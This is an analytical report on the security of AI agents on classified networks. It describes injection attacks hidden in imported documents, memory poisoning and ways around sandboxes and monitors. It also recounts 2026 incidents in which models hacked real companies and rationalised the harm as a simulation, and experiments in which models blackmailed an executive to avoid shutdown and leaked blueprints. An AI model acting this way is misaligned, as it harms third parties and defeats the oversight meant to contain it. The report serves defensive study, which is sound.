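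In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how far better design could reduce the problem, using a simulation that did not run a language model. They spread tasks of up to 20 linked tool calls over several agents, made some of the calls introduce a sensitive label, and counted how many calls ended up sensitive. Fewer did when agents could pass data directly to one another than when they sent it through a coordinator, because the coordinator picked up every label. When four calls in a task of 20 introduced a sensitive label, a central coordinator raised the share of calls that ended up sensitive by about five percentage points over the ideal arrangement. Using more agents also helped, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them.

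These improvements make the system harder to guard, because somebody has to monitor every link between agents. Five agents that can all talk to one another have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. Even the ideal arrangement did not stop labels from creeping upward, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that a usable system also needs declassification, a way to lower labels.

A system could instead try to work out which inputs influenced an output. In tests with a small open model, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way, but missed an influence in 3.9 per cent of episodes. At that rate, if an office's agents completed 1,000 tasks a day, about 39 would involve a miss. A company might accept that to get a more useful agent, but on a classified network each miss could put a secret under too low a label.

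### Two analysts and one shared agent

Suppose Ana and Ben study the same foreign shipyard and both hold Secret clearances. Ana has access to Harbour, which contains satellite images of the yard. Ben has access to Lantern, which contains reports from a manager there whom the agency has recruited. Their supervisor, Carla, can see both. The office runs one agent for all three through a service account that can open everything. This arrangement is common outside government. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents by default act as a single user with full access to all their tools and data.

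Ana's images show an empty dry dock. The manager wrote in the latest report that faulty pumps have delayed two submarines until March. Few people in the yard know about the pumps, so anyone who learns this detail can guess that the agency has a source inside. When Ana asks the agent why the dock is empty, the secret can reach her in several ways.

- **In a summary.** The agent searches all the files, finds the manager's report and tells Ana that faulty pumps have delayed the submarines. It has not quoted the report or mentioned Lantern, so a filter that looks for classification markings and code words lets the answer through.
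- **From shared memory.** Ben asked about the dock yesterday, and the agent saved a note that pumps were the cause. Today the agent finds the note and uses it in its answer to Ana, even if it no longer opens Ben's files when it works for her.
- **Through a search result.** The search tool hides Ben's reports from Ana but tells her "1 result withheld". She tries "engines", "welding" and "pumps" in turn, and only the last search produces the message. She has learned the subject of a report that she cannot open.

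These leaks can happen without an attacker and without a model that has memorised secrets in its weights. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) warn that agents with memory can bring up sensitive data from earlier sessions. They propose creating a new agent for each task, giving it only the data it needs and shutting it down afterwards.

A label can also list the people who may read a document. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use such labels in an agent system they built at Microsoft. When the agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result:

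{Ana, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla} = {Carla}.

The system would correctly block Ana from seeing the summary. It would also block Ben, who isn't allowed to see what the satellites show. If Carla were on leave and had no deputy, the agent could write a report that nobody was allowed to open. The rule also blocks harmless answers. If the agent had read both files but told Ana only the length of the dock, which comes from her own images, the label would still be {Carla}.

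The office can avoid the problem by having the agent use Ana's account when it works for Ana and by giving each analyst a separate context window, memory and search index. The agent then never opens Ben's report on her behalf. This stops all three leaks, but the agent can no longer connect the empty dock with the faulty pumps, and finding such connections may be why the office wanted an agent. Carla could ask her own agent to compare the two compartments and then decide herself what to tell Ana, so the declassification would be a human decision.

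Labels that record only a classification level cannot enforce need-to-know, because they allow a Secret message to go to any colleague with a Secret clearance. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a similar problem in commercial systems, where an agent can send a harmless public summary to the wrong person. Rules in the paper's system can also specify who may receive a document, which tool must have produced it and how many times the agent may send it.

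### When harmless facts become secret together

A catering order, a railway booking and a list of cancelled holidays may all be unclassified. Together they may show which army unit is about to leave and when. This problem, aggregation, is why US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items. Denning's lattice cannot express it, because combining equal labels never produces a higher one:

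Unclassified ⊔ Unclassified = Unclassified.

An agent could assemble a unit's plans from many documents, each labelled as safe to post, and put them on a noticeboard. A system that tracked every label perfectly would not stop it. Agents make this more likely than human analysts do, because an agent can read thousands of files to answer one question. A site could limit how many records on one subject an agent may retrieve. It could also add rules against particular combinations, such as a unit's name with a date and a destination, but these rules cover only the combinations that somebody thought of in advance.

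Tracking labels also depends on the labels being right, and the Pentagon says they often aren't. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a 5 October memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blames outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications". An earlier notice to industry mentioned high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Within six months, the Pentagon is to start a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now.

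Better labels would improve every defence that relies on them, but Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that AI could also misclassify documents faster than people do. He also raised the problem of aggregation, since faster declassification could give adversaries more fragments to piece together. Wallin still thought the Pentagon was right to worry about over-classification, and that most of the information was probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But if agents across the Pentagon relied on ACME's labels, one systematic error could give them all access to the same kind of document. A tool that reads documents to classify them could also encounter a hidden instruction to choose a lower level.

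### Hostile documents behind an air gap

Prompt injections can enter an isolated network in the foreign news, captured files and intercepted email that intelligence agencies import. An adversary who expects this can hide instructions in white text on a white page, so that a human reader will not see them but software will still extract them. A malware scan will not catch an injected instruction because it is ordinary text.

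The agent then acts with the permissions of its account. If a captured document contains an instruction to copy every Lantern report into a folder that the whole office can open, an agent using Ana's account will fail because Ana cannot open Lantern. An agent using the shared service account can copy them, and the file server will process the request as an ordinary one from an authorised user.

The attacker would still need an accomplice or an approved transfer to the low side to get those reports past the air gap. But an accomplice's job would be much easier, because a recruited clerk with no access to Lantern could wait for the files to appear in the shared folder without making a suspicious search.

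*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) gives some evidence that sensitive information can leak locally even when an attack fails to send it out. Its experiments gave agents a task they could complete only by calling a malicious tool. Without a warning label on the tool, the attack sent out sensitive information in every run. With the label, it did so in 1.7 per cent of runs, but the information still leaked locally in 137 of 180 runs. In some of these runs, the agent fetched the attacker's command through a gateway and carried it out, which an air gap might have prevented. In others, the agent avoided the tool but explored the sensitive files on its own after reading the tool's code. The experiments did not use an isolated network, but the second kind of leak needs no outside connection, so an air gap would not stop it.

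Sabotage doesn't need an outside connection either, since an instruction to delete old drafts or change a column of coordinates can be carried out inside the network. An adversary may prefer to corrupt the analysis, since that could influence a decision without triggering an alarm. The hidden text could include an instruction to describe the shipyard's deliveries as unchanged. The agent wouldn't need unusual tools or break any access rules, and Ana would receive a well-written summary that was wrong. She could discover the error only by reading the documents herself.

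The air gap makes it harder to develop attacks that hijack an agent through what it reads, because attackers cannot see the agent's instructions or find out whether an attempt worked. They can still practise on a commercial version of the same model and plant many variants in the hope that one succeeds.

If an agent has long-term memory, a single successful attack can keep affecting it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac in which a planted document put instructions into the app's long-term memory. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker. An isolated network would block that transmission, but an instruction to play down deliveries to a certain port could stay in the agent's memory and distort its reports for months.

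The nearest thing to testimony from inside the US military is a concern about possible attacks rather than an account of a real one. In August 2026, Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's cyber defence, asked companies for help in adding agents to its networks without creating new weaknesses. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," Sok said, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). The Army wants a master switch that can stop pending actions within seconds and a way to undo an agent's commands. These would help against sabotage, but neither can reverse the influence of a false report on a commander who has already read it.

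### Instructions, filters and fewer tools

The easiest defence is to tell the model to be careful. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested this with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models' instructions required explicit approval before any dangerous operation, such as deleting a protected file. The models still permitted 78.1 per cent of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7 per cent of those in which the attacker had disguised the command.

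The models would do better under close supervision than these figures suggest, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request. The models were also inconsistent, which is harder to excuse. When Jing presented each case five times with the randomness setting at zero, all five answers agreed in only 49 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

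A filter can inspect each document for hidden instructions before the agent reads it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences based on AI models can greatly reduce successful attacks, but argues that persistent attackers have always found a way past them. An attacker needs to find only one wording that the filter misses. Intelligence material also contains many genuine instructions, such as military orders and repair manuals, so a strict filter would block documents that analysts need.

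Removing tools limits what a hijacked agent can do. Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. Against an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o, now an old model, 152 attacks succeeded. When the model first discarded the tools it did not need for the task, the number fell to 20. If Ana asks only for a summary, her agent does not need tools for sending messages or deleting files. But this defence cannot help when the task requires the tool the attacker wants to misuse.

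### How much of the protection comes from the sandbox?

Organisations have long required one person to propose a payment and another to approve it. Jing's September 2026 study applies this separation of duties to agents. A planner drafts each action, and a separate program, the policy gate, allows it, refuses it or asks a human. An executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records. All of this happens outside the model, so an attacker cannot switch it off by persuading the model. The final layer is a sandbox, which here means operating system restrictions on which files the agent's commands can change.

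Jing assumed that an attacker had taken full control of the agent and tried 117 disguised attacks on each version of the system.

| Protection | Successful attacks, out of 117 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 98.3% |
| A simple gate that checks the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| The full set of checks | 36 | 30.8% |
| The full set of checks and the sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

Together, the protections stopped 106 attacks that had worked before. The sandbox stopped 27 of them, which was about a quarter of the total but three-quarters of the attacks that had got past all the other checks. The gate checked commands by their form and missed some unusual ways of writing a file's location. The sandbox acted when a command tried to change the file, so how the location was written mattered less.

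The 7.7 per cent is partly an estimate, because it relies on a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran the suitable attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66, or 7.6 per cent, had an effect. The similarity of the two rates is somewhat misleading, because the model often mispredicted how the real sandbox would handle individual attacks. In a further comparison, switching off the real sandbox let 45 of 88 attacks run that it had otherwise stopped. The sandbox also allowed a deletion outside the permitted folder on one disk drive, though it blocked such deletions on another.

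The protections also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1 per cent. All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed changes in fewer places than the gate did. A site could reduce such refusals by giving the sandbox and the gate the same permissions.

In an early version of the system, the agent could get a file approved and then replace its contents before the file ran. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the file's exact contents and allowing it to be used only once. Tests that ran real commands revealed this flaw and three others, all of which Jing had missed when reviewing the design.

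These results concern destructive commands, so they provide little evidence about leaks between users or false analysis. In the shipyard example, the agent could stay inside its sandbox, pass every check and still tell Ana about the pumps. Sandboxes can also fail when several agents share a resource. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used a shared store of software packages to communicate between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. Isolated networks often need such a store because their users cannot download software from the internet.

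### Separate models for trusted and untrusted text

Another approach keeps hostile text away from the model that makes decisions. A planning model reads Ana's request and writes the steps: search for delivery reports, extract the dates, compare them and draft a summary. A second model, which has no tools, reads the reports and extracts the dates. The system stores the dates under a name such as "result 1", and the planning model refers to them by that name without seeing them. An instruction hidden in a report can make the second model give the wrong dates, but it cannot add a step that copies files.

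Some tasks require the planner to know what a document contains. If Ana wants the agent to alert Carla when a report mentions a new customer, the planner must know whether it does before choosing the next step. FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues, can restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker might still falsify that answer, but could hardly fit a new instruction into it.

FIDES also labels data and checks the labels before each tool call. With the separate models but no checks, 21 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and adding the checks reduced that number to zero. An ordinary agent with the same kind of checks also stopped every attack but became much less useful. The following table shows the share of simulated banking tasks that several systems completed when not under attack.

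| System and model | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | Always on | 75.0% |

The FIDES figures come from Costa and colleagues. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports the results for CaMeL, an earlier system with separate models, and for the newer Randori. Because the models differ, comparisons are safest within a row or between systems using the same model. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model, than with GPT-4o, so part of the performance loss may shrink as models improve.

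Strict rules against acting on untrusted text make agents worse at banking tasks, because many of those tasks ask the agent to read a bill from outside and pay it. Intelligence work often has the same structure. An analyst may want an agent to find a name in an intercepted email and search for it in other files, so that untrusted text determines the next search. Strict rules would forbid this, and looser ones would let an adversary steer the search.

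### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Tracking labels correctly is hard because a program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. For example, a program might start by setting a marker to "source exists" and change it to "no source" only if a search of Lantern finds nothing. A simple tracker labels the marker secret only when the program changes it. If Lantern contains a report, the program never changes the marker, so the marker stays public and reveals that the report exists. Garby and colleagues found this kind of error in CaMeL.

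They also found that CaMeL restarts a blocked program without tracking what the block reveals. Each attempt can leak the answer to one yes-or-no question. A six-digit map reference is one of a million possibilities, so 20 answers are enough to identify it.

To rule out such errors, Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and proved a version of noninterference for every program written in it. They checked each step of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Randori, an agent written in this language, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack needed a tool call that the agent's plan would never contain, so keeping hostile text away from the planner would generally have been enough to stop those attacks, even without the proof.

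In both successful attacks, the user told the agent to make a payment according to a file, which the attacker had replaced with a false request. The agent followed the user's instruction using false information. Label tracking can stop this only by forbidding the agent to act on any untrusted file. When Garby and colleagues removed Randori's ability to treat selected untrusted data as trusted, the share of tasks it completed fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent with one model and from about 65 to 54 per cent with another. An intelligence agency would face the same problem if an agent accurately summarised a forged report.

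The proven guarantees also allow some leaks. The guarantee for Garby and colleagues' language permits a secret to affect whether a program finishes, which an observer may notice. Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee, which covers the data an agent sends but not the timing of its actions or what someone could infer from its choice of actions. If the agent messages Carla only when Lantern contains something new, anyone who can see that a message went out learns something about Lantern. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because an agent could hardly write anything at a lower level after reading a secret.

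A proof about software holds only if its assumptions are true. Shivakumar and colleagues used Lean to verify the core of their permission system, but they assume that the labels are correct, that tools meant to remove secrets do remove them, and that the written policy says what its authors meant. The system cannot enforce a rule that the policy omits. Changing a policy can also have surprising effects. For example, an agent may be allowed to delete file A once and file B once, and an administrator then extends the permission for B to cover either file. The agent can now delete A twice, and if it uses the wider permission on A, it can no longer delete B. Shivakumar and colleagues' system checks whether a change would block legitimate tasks, but a change that passes can still allow something dangerous. A classified site would face such changes whenever an analyst joined or left a compartment.

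Somebody also has to decide when a label may be lowered. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) enforces its rules in ordinary code but asks a separate language model whether a proposed message is unrelated to the protected records. That model can also make mistakes, which brings back some of the uncertainty the code was meant to remove. In the shipyard office, Carla would decide. She knows both compartments and might notice that a remark about pumps points to a source. But Costa and colleagues warn that people grow tired of confirmation requests when they receive too many. If the agent asks Carla to release 50 messages a day, she may approve the one about the pumps without reading it.

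## What have capable agents done when given tools on a network?

An agent can do damage on a network without being hijacked. It may be skilled enough to break into systems it was not meant to reach, and it may do so to complete an ordinary task. Most evidence about agents' skill comes from simulated networks, and most evidence about their conduct comes from experiments and a series of accidents in 2026. None of the tests and accidents described here took place on a classified network. An agency that caught an agent misbehaving on one would have good reason to keep the case secret, so the lack of public reports is little evidence of how agents behave there. Eubank's remark that none of the Army's agents had strayed is a rare public statement on the subject.

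### Breaking into a hardened network for $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures their hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small company network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had gained access. In December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

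The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, with signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The models started on a machine with hacking tools and a network connection but no passwords for the company's systems. AISI gave them no guidance beyond their objective, which was to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator. This would give them control of that section's Windows computers.

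GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above about 78 per cent.

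AISI listed many caveats, and some of them matter less on a classified network than they would in an ordinary company:

- **Safeguards.** AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public products. An isolated copy may lack those safeguards too.
- **Defenders.** The range had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. Military networks do have defenders, and the test does not show whether they would have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours.
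- **Old patches.** The range's software updates dated from before September 2026. This is probably realistic for an isolated network, where updates arrive late.
- **A missing protection.** AISI had turned off a Windows feature that guards stored login credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. A well-run classified site might have it on.
- **A set-up error.** A badly configured router let the models fake connections from inside the network and skip its outer defences. This shortcut would matter a great deal to an outside attacker, but an analyst's agent is already inside.
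- **An unusual design.** The range was small, with no real users, old software or cloud services. AISI considers a network without cloud services unusual for a company, but many isolated military networks look more like that.

An agent that can execute code can write the attack tools it lacks. The Astra models built and repaired their own. The Pentagon has not named the versions of ChatGPT it uses on classified networks, so it is unclear whether either Astra model runs on one.

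*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes tests of whether models can find and exploit a way into such a network on their own. AISI told the models to attack, so their success shows what they can do but not whether they would do it unasked. The summer's accidents provide some evidence on whether models would.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

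On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and had then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

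In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The first search had missed it. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs. Each exercise required the model to break into a machine in a fictional setting and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions did not limit where the model could look. According to them, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

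| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
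| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained them away as features of a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided it was on a copy of the whole internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |

Mythos 5 went the furthest. It read in the exercise's documents that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. It decided to publish malicious code under that package's name. Early in the run it reasoned that doing this on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet it saw was simulated. It spent most of the session trying to open an account, for which it had to find an email provider and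 searched for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to buy the number. Fifteen systems installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that security company's live database.

In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had believed what the instructions told them. By September it instead attributed the behaviour to two faults in the models, biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own, worked together or hidden what they did.

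### Who can be trusted to know that a network is isolated?

Anthropic and Irregular both specialise in testing dangerous systems, and both believed the exercises were sealed. The first break-in was in January, but neither company discovered the open connection until July. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions either.

The outer boundary of a classified network gets far more scrutiny than a company's test range, and a true air gap would have stopped the models from reaching the internet. But the same mistake could happen at a boundary inside the network. For example, if someone connected the Army's sandbox to live systems too early, an agent practising an attack could hit them. Military exercises also use invented units and targets, and an agent could confuse one with a real namesake, as Opus 4.7 did. A site can reduce this risk by using the agent's own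 account to test what the agent can reach, and repeating the test after each network change.

An agent's own judgement is a poor substitute for this test. Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's tool calls to fresh copies of the model, one result at a time, and the copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could interpret the evidence correctly, but the hours of work it had already done seem to have biased its interpretation.

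Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Another model simulated the tool results in these replays, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what would happen on a real network.

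Reminders also quickly became less effective. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three steps earlier. An instruction at the start of a long task may therefore do little to keep an analyst's agent out of files it does not need, whereas limits on the agent's account would not weaken as the task went on.

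Monitoring the model's written reasoning has a related weakness. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews this reasoning after a run for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's arguments led it to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

### Other accidents, and a sceptical view

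AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test. In 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent had acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so a false belief about isolation could not have caused the incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it and paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most testing about two months later, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests. AISI discovered the incident through the unusual transfers, but an agent that altered files inside an air-gapped network might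 produce no outgoing traffic.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, writes that in most of the summer's cases involving Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. People also leave passwords in scripts and old emails on isolated networks, where an agent with a file search tool could find them. A site that wants to keep its agents within bounds would have to remove these passwords first.

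Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins would not have happened without prompting. This is a fair criticism of headlines about models escaping on their own. The models in Anthropic's exercises had been told to hack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about an agent that summarises reports on a shipyard, but much better evidence about the agents Army Cyber Command is building for jobs such as exploitation analyst, because those agents will work on similar tasks.

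Newer models may be less reckless, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a real simulation, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30 per cent. But on 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra was later one of the two models that beat Zero Energy.

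### Blackmail and stolen blueprints in an invented company

In the accidents, agents went too far with a task. Older experiments tested whether an agent would deliberately turn against its employer. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in an invented company and let each one read and send emails. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Its instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction.

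Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals. In another scenario, every model tested leaked military blueprints to an outsider at least some of the time when this served its assigned goal. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not end it.

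The leak scenario resembles what people running a classified site fear, although an air gap would block the email to the outsider. All of these models are now old, and the researchers had not seen such behaviour in real use.

The most obvious objection is that the scenario was set up to produce this result. Lynch and colleagues put the executive's secret next to the shutdown plan and left the model few other ways to reach its goal, so it may have been completing a familiar plot. Summerfield and colleagues at AISI argued more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on scheming by AI models relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked proper comparison conditions and was too quick to describe models in human terms. They compared this work to studies from the 1960s and 1970s that overestimated apes' language abilities.

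One result from Lynch and colleagues suggests the opposite bias. They asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test, and sorted the runs by its answer. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it answered that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it answered that it was a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, artificial scenarios could understate the danger. But the researchers did not control what the model concluded, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap.

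In the 2026 accidents, believing that the environment was simulated had the opposite effect. Mythos 5 concluded that the internet was simulated and treated this as a reason to attack. In the rebuilt scenario, its successors took harmful actions only after stating that the scenario was simulated. The difference may be that a model has reason to behave well if it suspects a test of its ethics, but reason to hack if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise. So a site cannot predict how an agent will behave on the live network simply by adjusting its test results up or down.

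The accidents also partly answer the objection about rigged stories, because nobody designed them to provoke bad behaviour. But they support a narrower fear than the blackmail experiments do. Real agents have broken into systems to finish a job, but none of the Claude incidents involved revenge or an attempt to avoid shutdown. A classified site therefore has more reason to worry about agents exceeding their instructions than about agents plotting against it.

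### Can training and outside review make agents safe enough?

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, although advising someone is quite different from acting as an agent. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why.

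Training directly on cases that resembled the test raised the models' scores on it but did not improve their results in separate audits. Before trusting a good score, a government buyer should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on material like the test. The buyer should also be cautious about audits, because Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5. The company had never tested its models in an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no permitted solution.

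In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave an outside opinion on Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of their training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

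METR's assessment offers a classified site limited reassurance. It covered the risk of a catastrophe, and an agent could expose a recruited source or corrupt a targeting database without causing harm on that scale. METR's main reason for reassurance also weakens as models become more capable, so a site that switches to a stronger model would need a new assessment.

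## How far can a model be managed like a human insider?

An agency that cannot rule out misconduct by a model has the same problem with its staff. Governments have spent decades working out how to give secrets to people who might misuse them, and some researchers and officers now want to manage AI agents the same way. The evidence about people is good, because official investigators have described how insiders took secrets out of US classified networks. Evidence about models still comes from tests and accidents outside those networks.

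### How a government decides whom to trust

An applicant for a US clearance fills in a long questionnaire about jobs, debts, foreign contacts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then weighs the findings against 13 published guidelines on matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, money problems and past handling of protected information. The adjudicator considers the whole person, so an old debt does not automatically disqualify an applicant.

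The government used to repeat background investigations every five years for Top Secret access and every ten for Secret. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, it is moving to continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking criminal, financial and other records and alert security officials to a change, such as an arrest.

Cleared staff face limits besides need-to-know. Two-person control requires two authorised people for the most dangerous tasks, such as handling a nuclear weapon, so a traitor needs an accomplice. User activity monitoring records what people open, copy and print on a network, and looks for unusual patterns.

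### The programme that followed Manning

Chelsea Manning's job as an intelligence analyst in Iraq gave her access to the files she copied. According to the White House, a committee formed after the WikiLeaks disclosures proposed the reforms that President Obama ordered on 7 October 2011 in Executive Order 13587. The order required every agency with access to a classified network to appoint a senior official responsible for protecting classified information, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance.

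The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contain the order and the minimum standards that followed in November 2012. Agencies must be able to monitor user activity on all classified networks. They must also pool information that separate offices used to keep, including polygraph reports, travel records, disciplinary files and print logs. Cleared employees get training within 30 days of starting and every year after, and they sign a statement acknowledging that the agency may use the monitoring against them.

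The standards define an insider as "any person with authorized access" to government resources, and they include harm the insider does "unwittingly". An agent that sends a secret to the wrong colleague by mistake would fit this definition, except that it is not a person.

### How Snowden and Teixeira got through

Agencies had 180 days, until May 2013, to set up their programmes. That month Edward Snowden, a contractor who had administered National Security Agency (NSA) computers in Hawaii, flew to Hong Kong with classified files. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he took more than 1.5 million documents. The review is hostile to Snowden, whom many people regard as a whistleblower, and the committee's staff interviewed neither him nor his NSA colleagues. But it also criticises the agencies and describes their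 failures in detail.

The investigators who renewed Snowden's clearance in 2011 never spoke to his former supervisors at the CIA, and found no character references beyond the two he had supplied, his mother and his girlfriend. An entry in a shared database later led the CIA to refuse him access, but the NSA had checked the database about three weeks before the entry was added, and the system did not send an alert.

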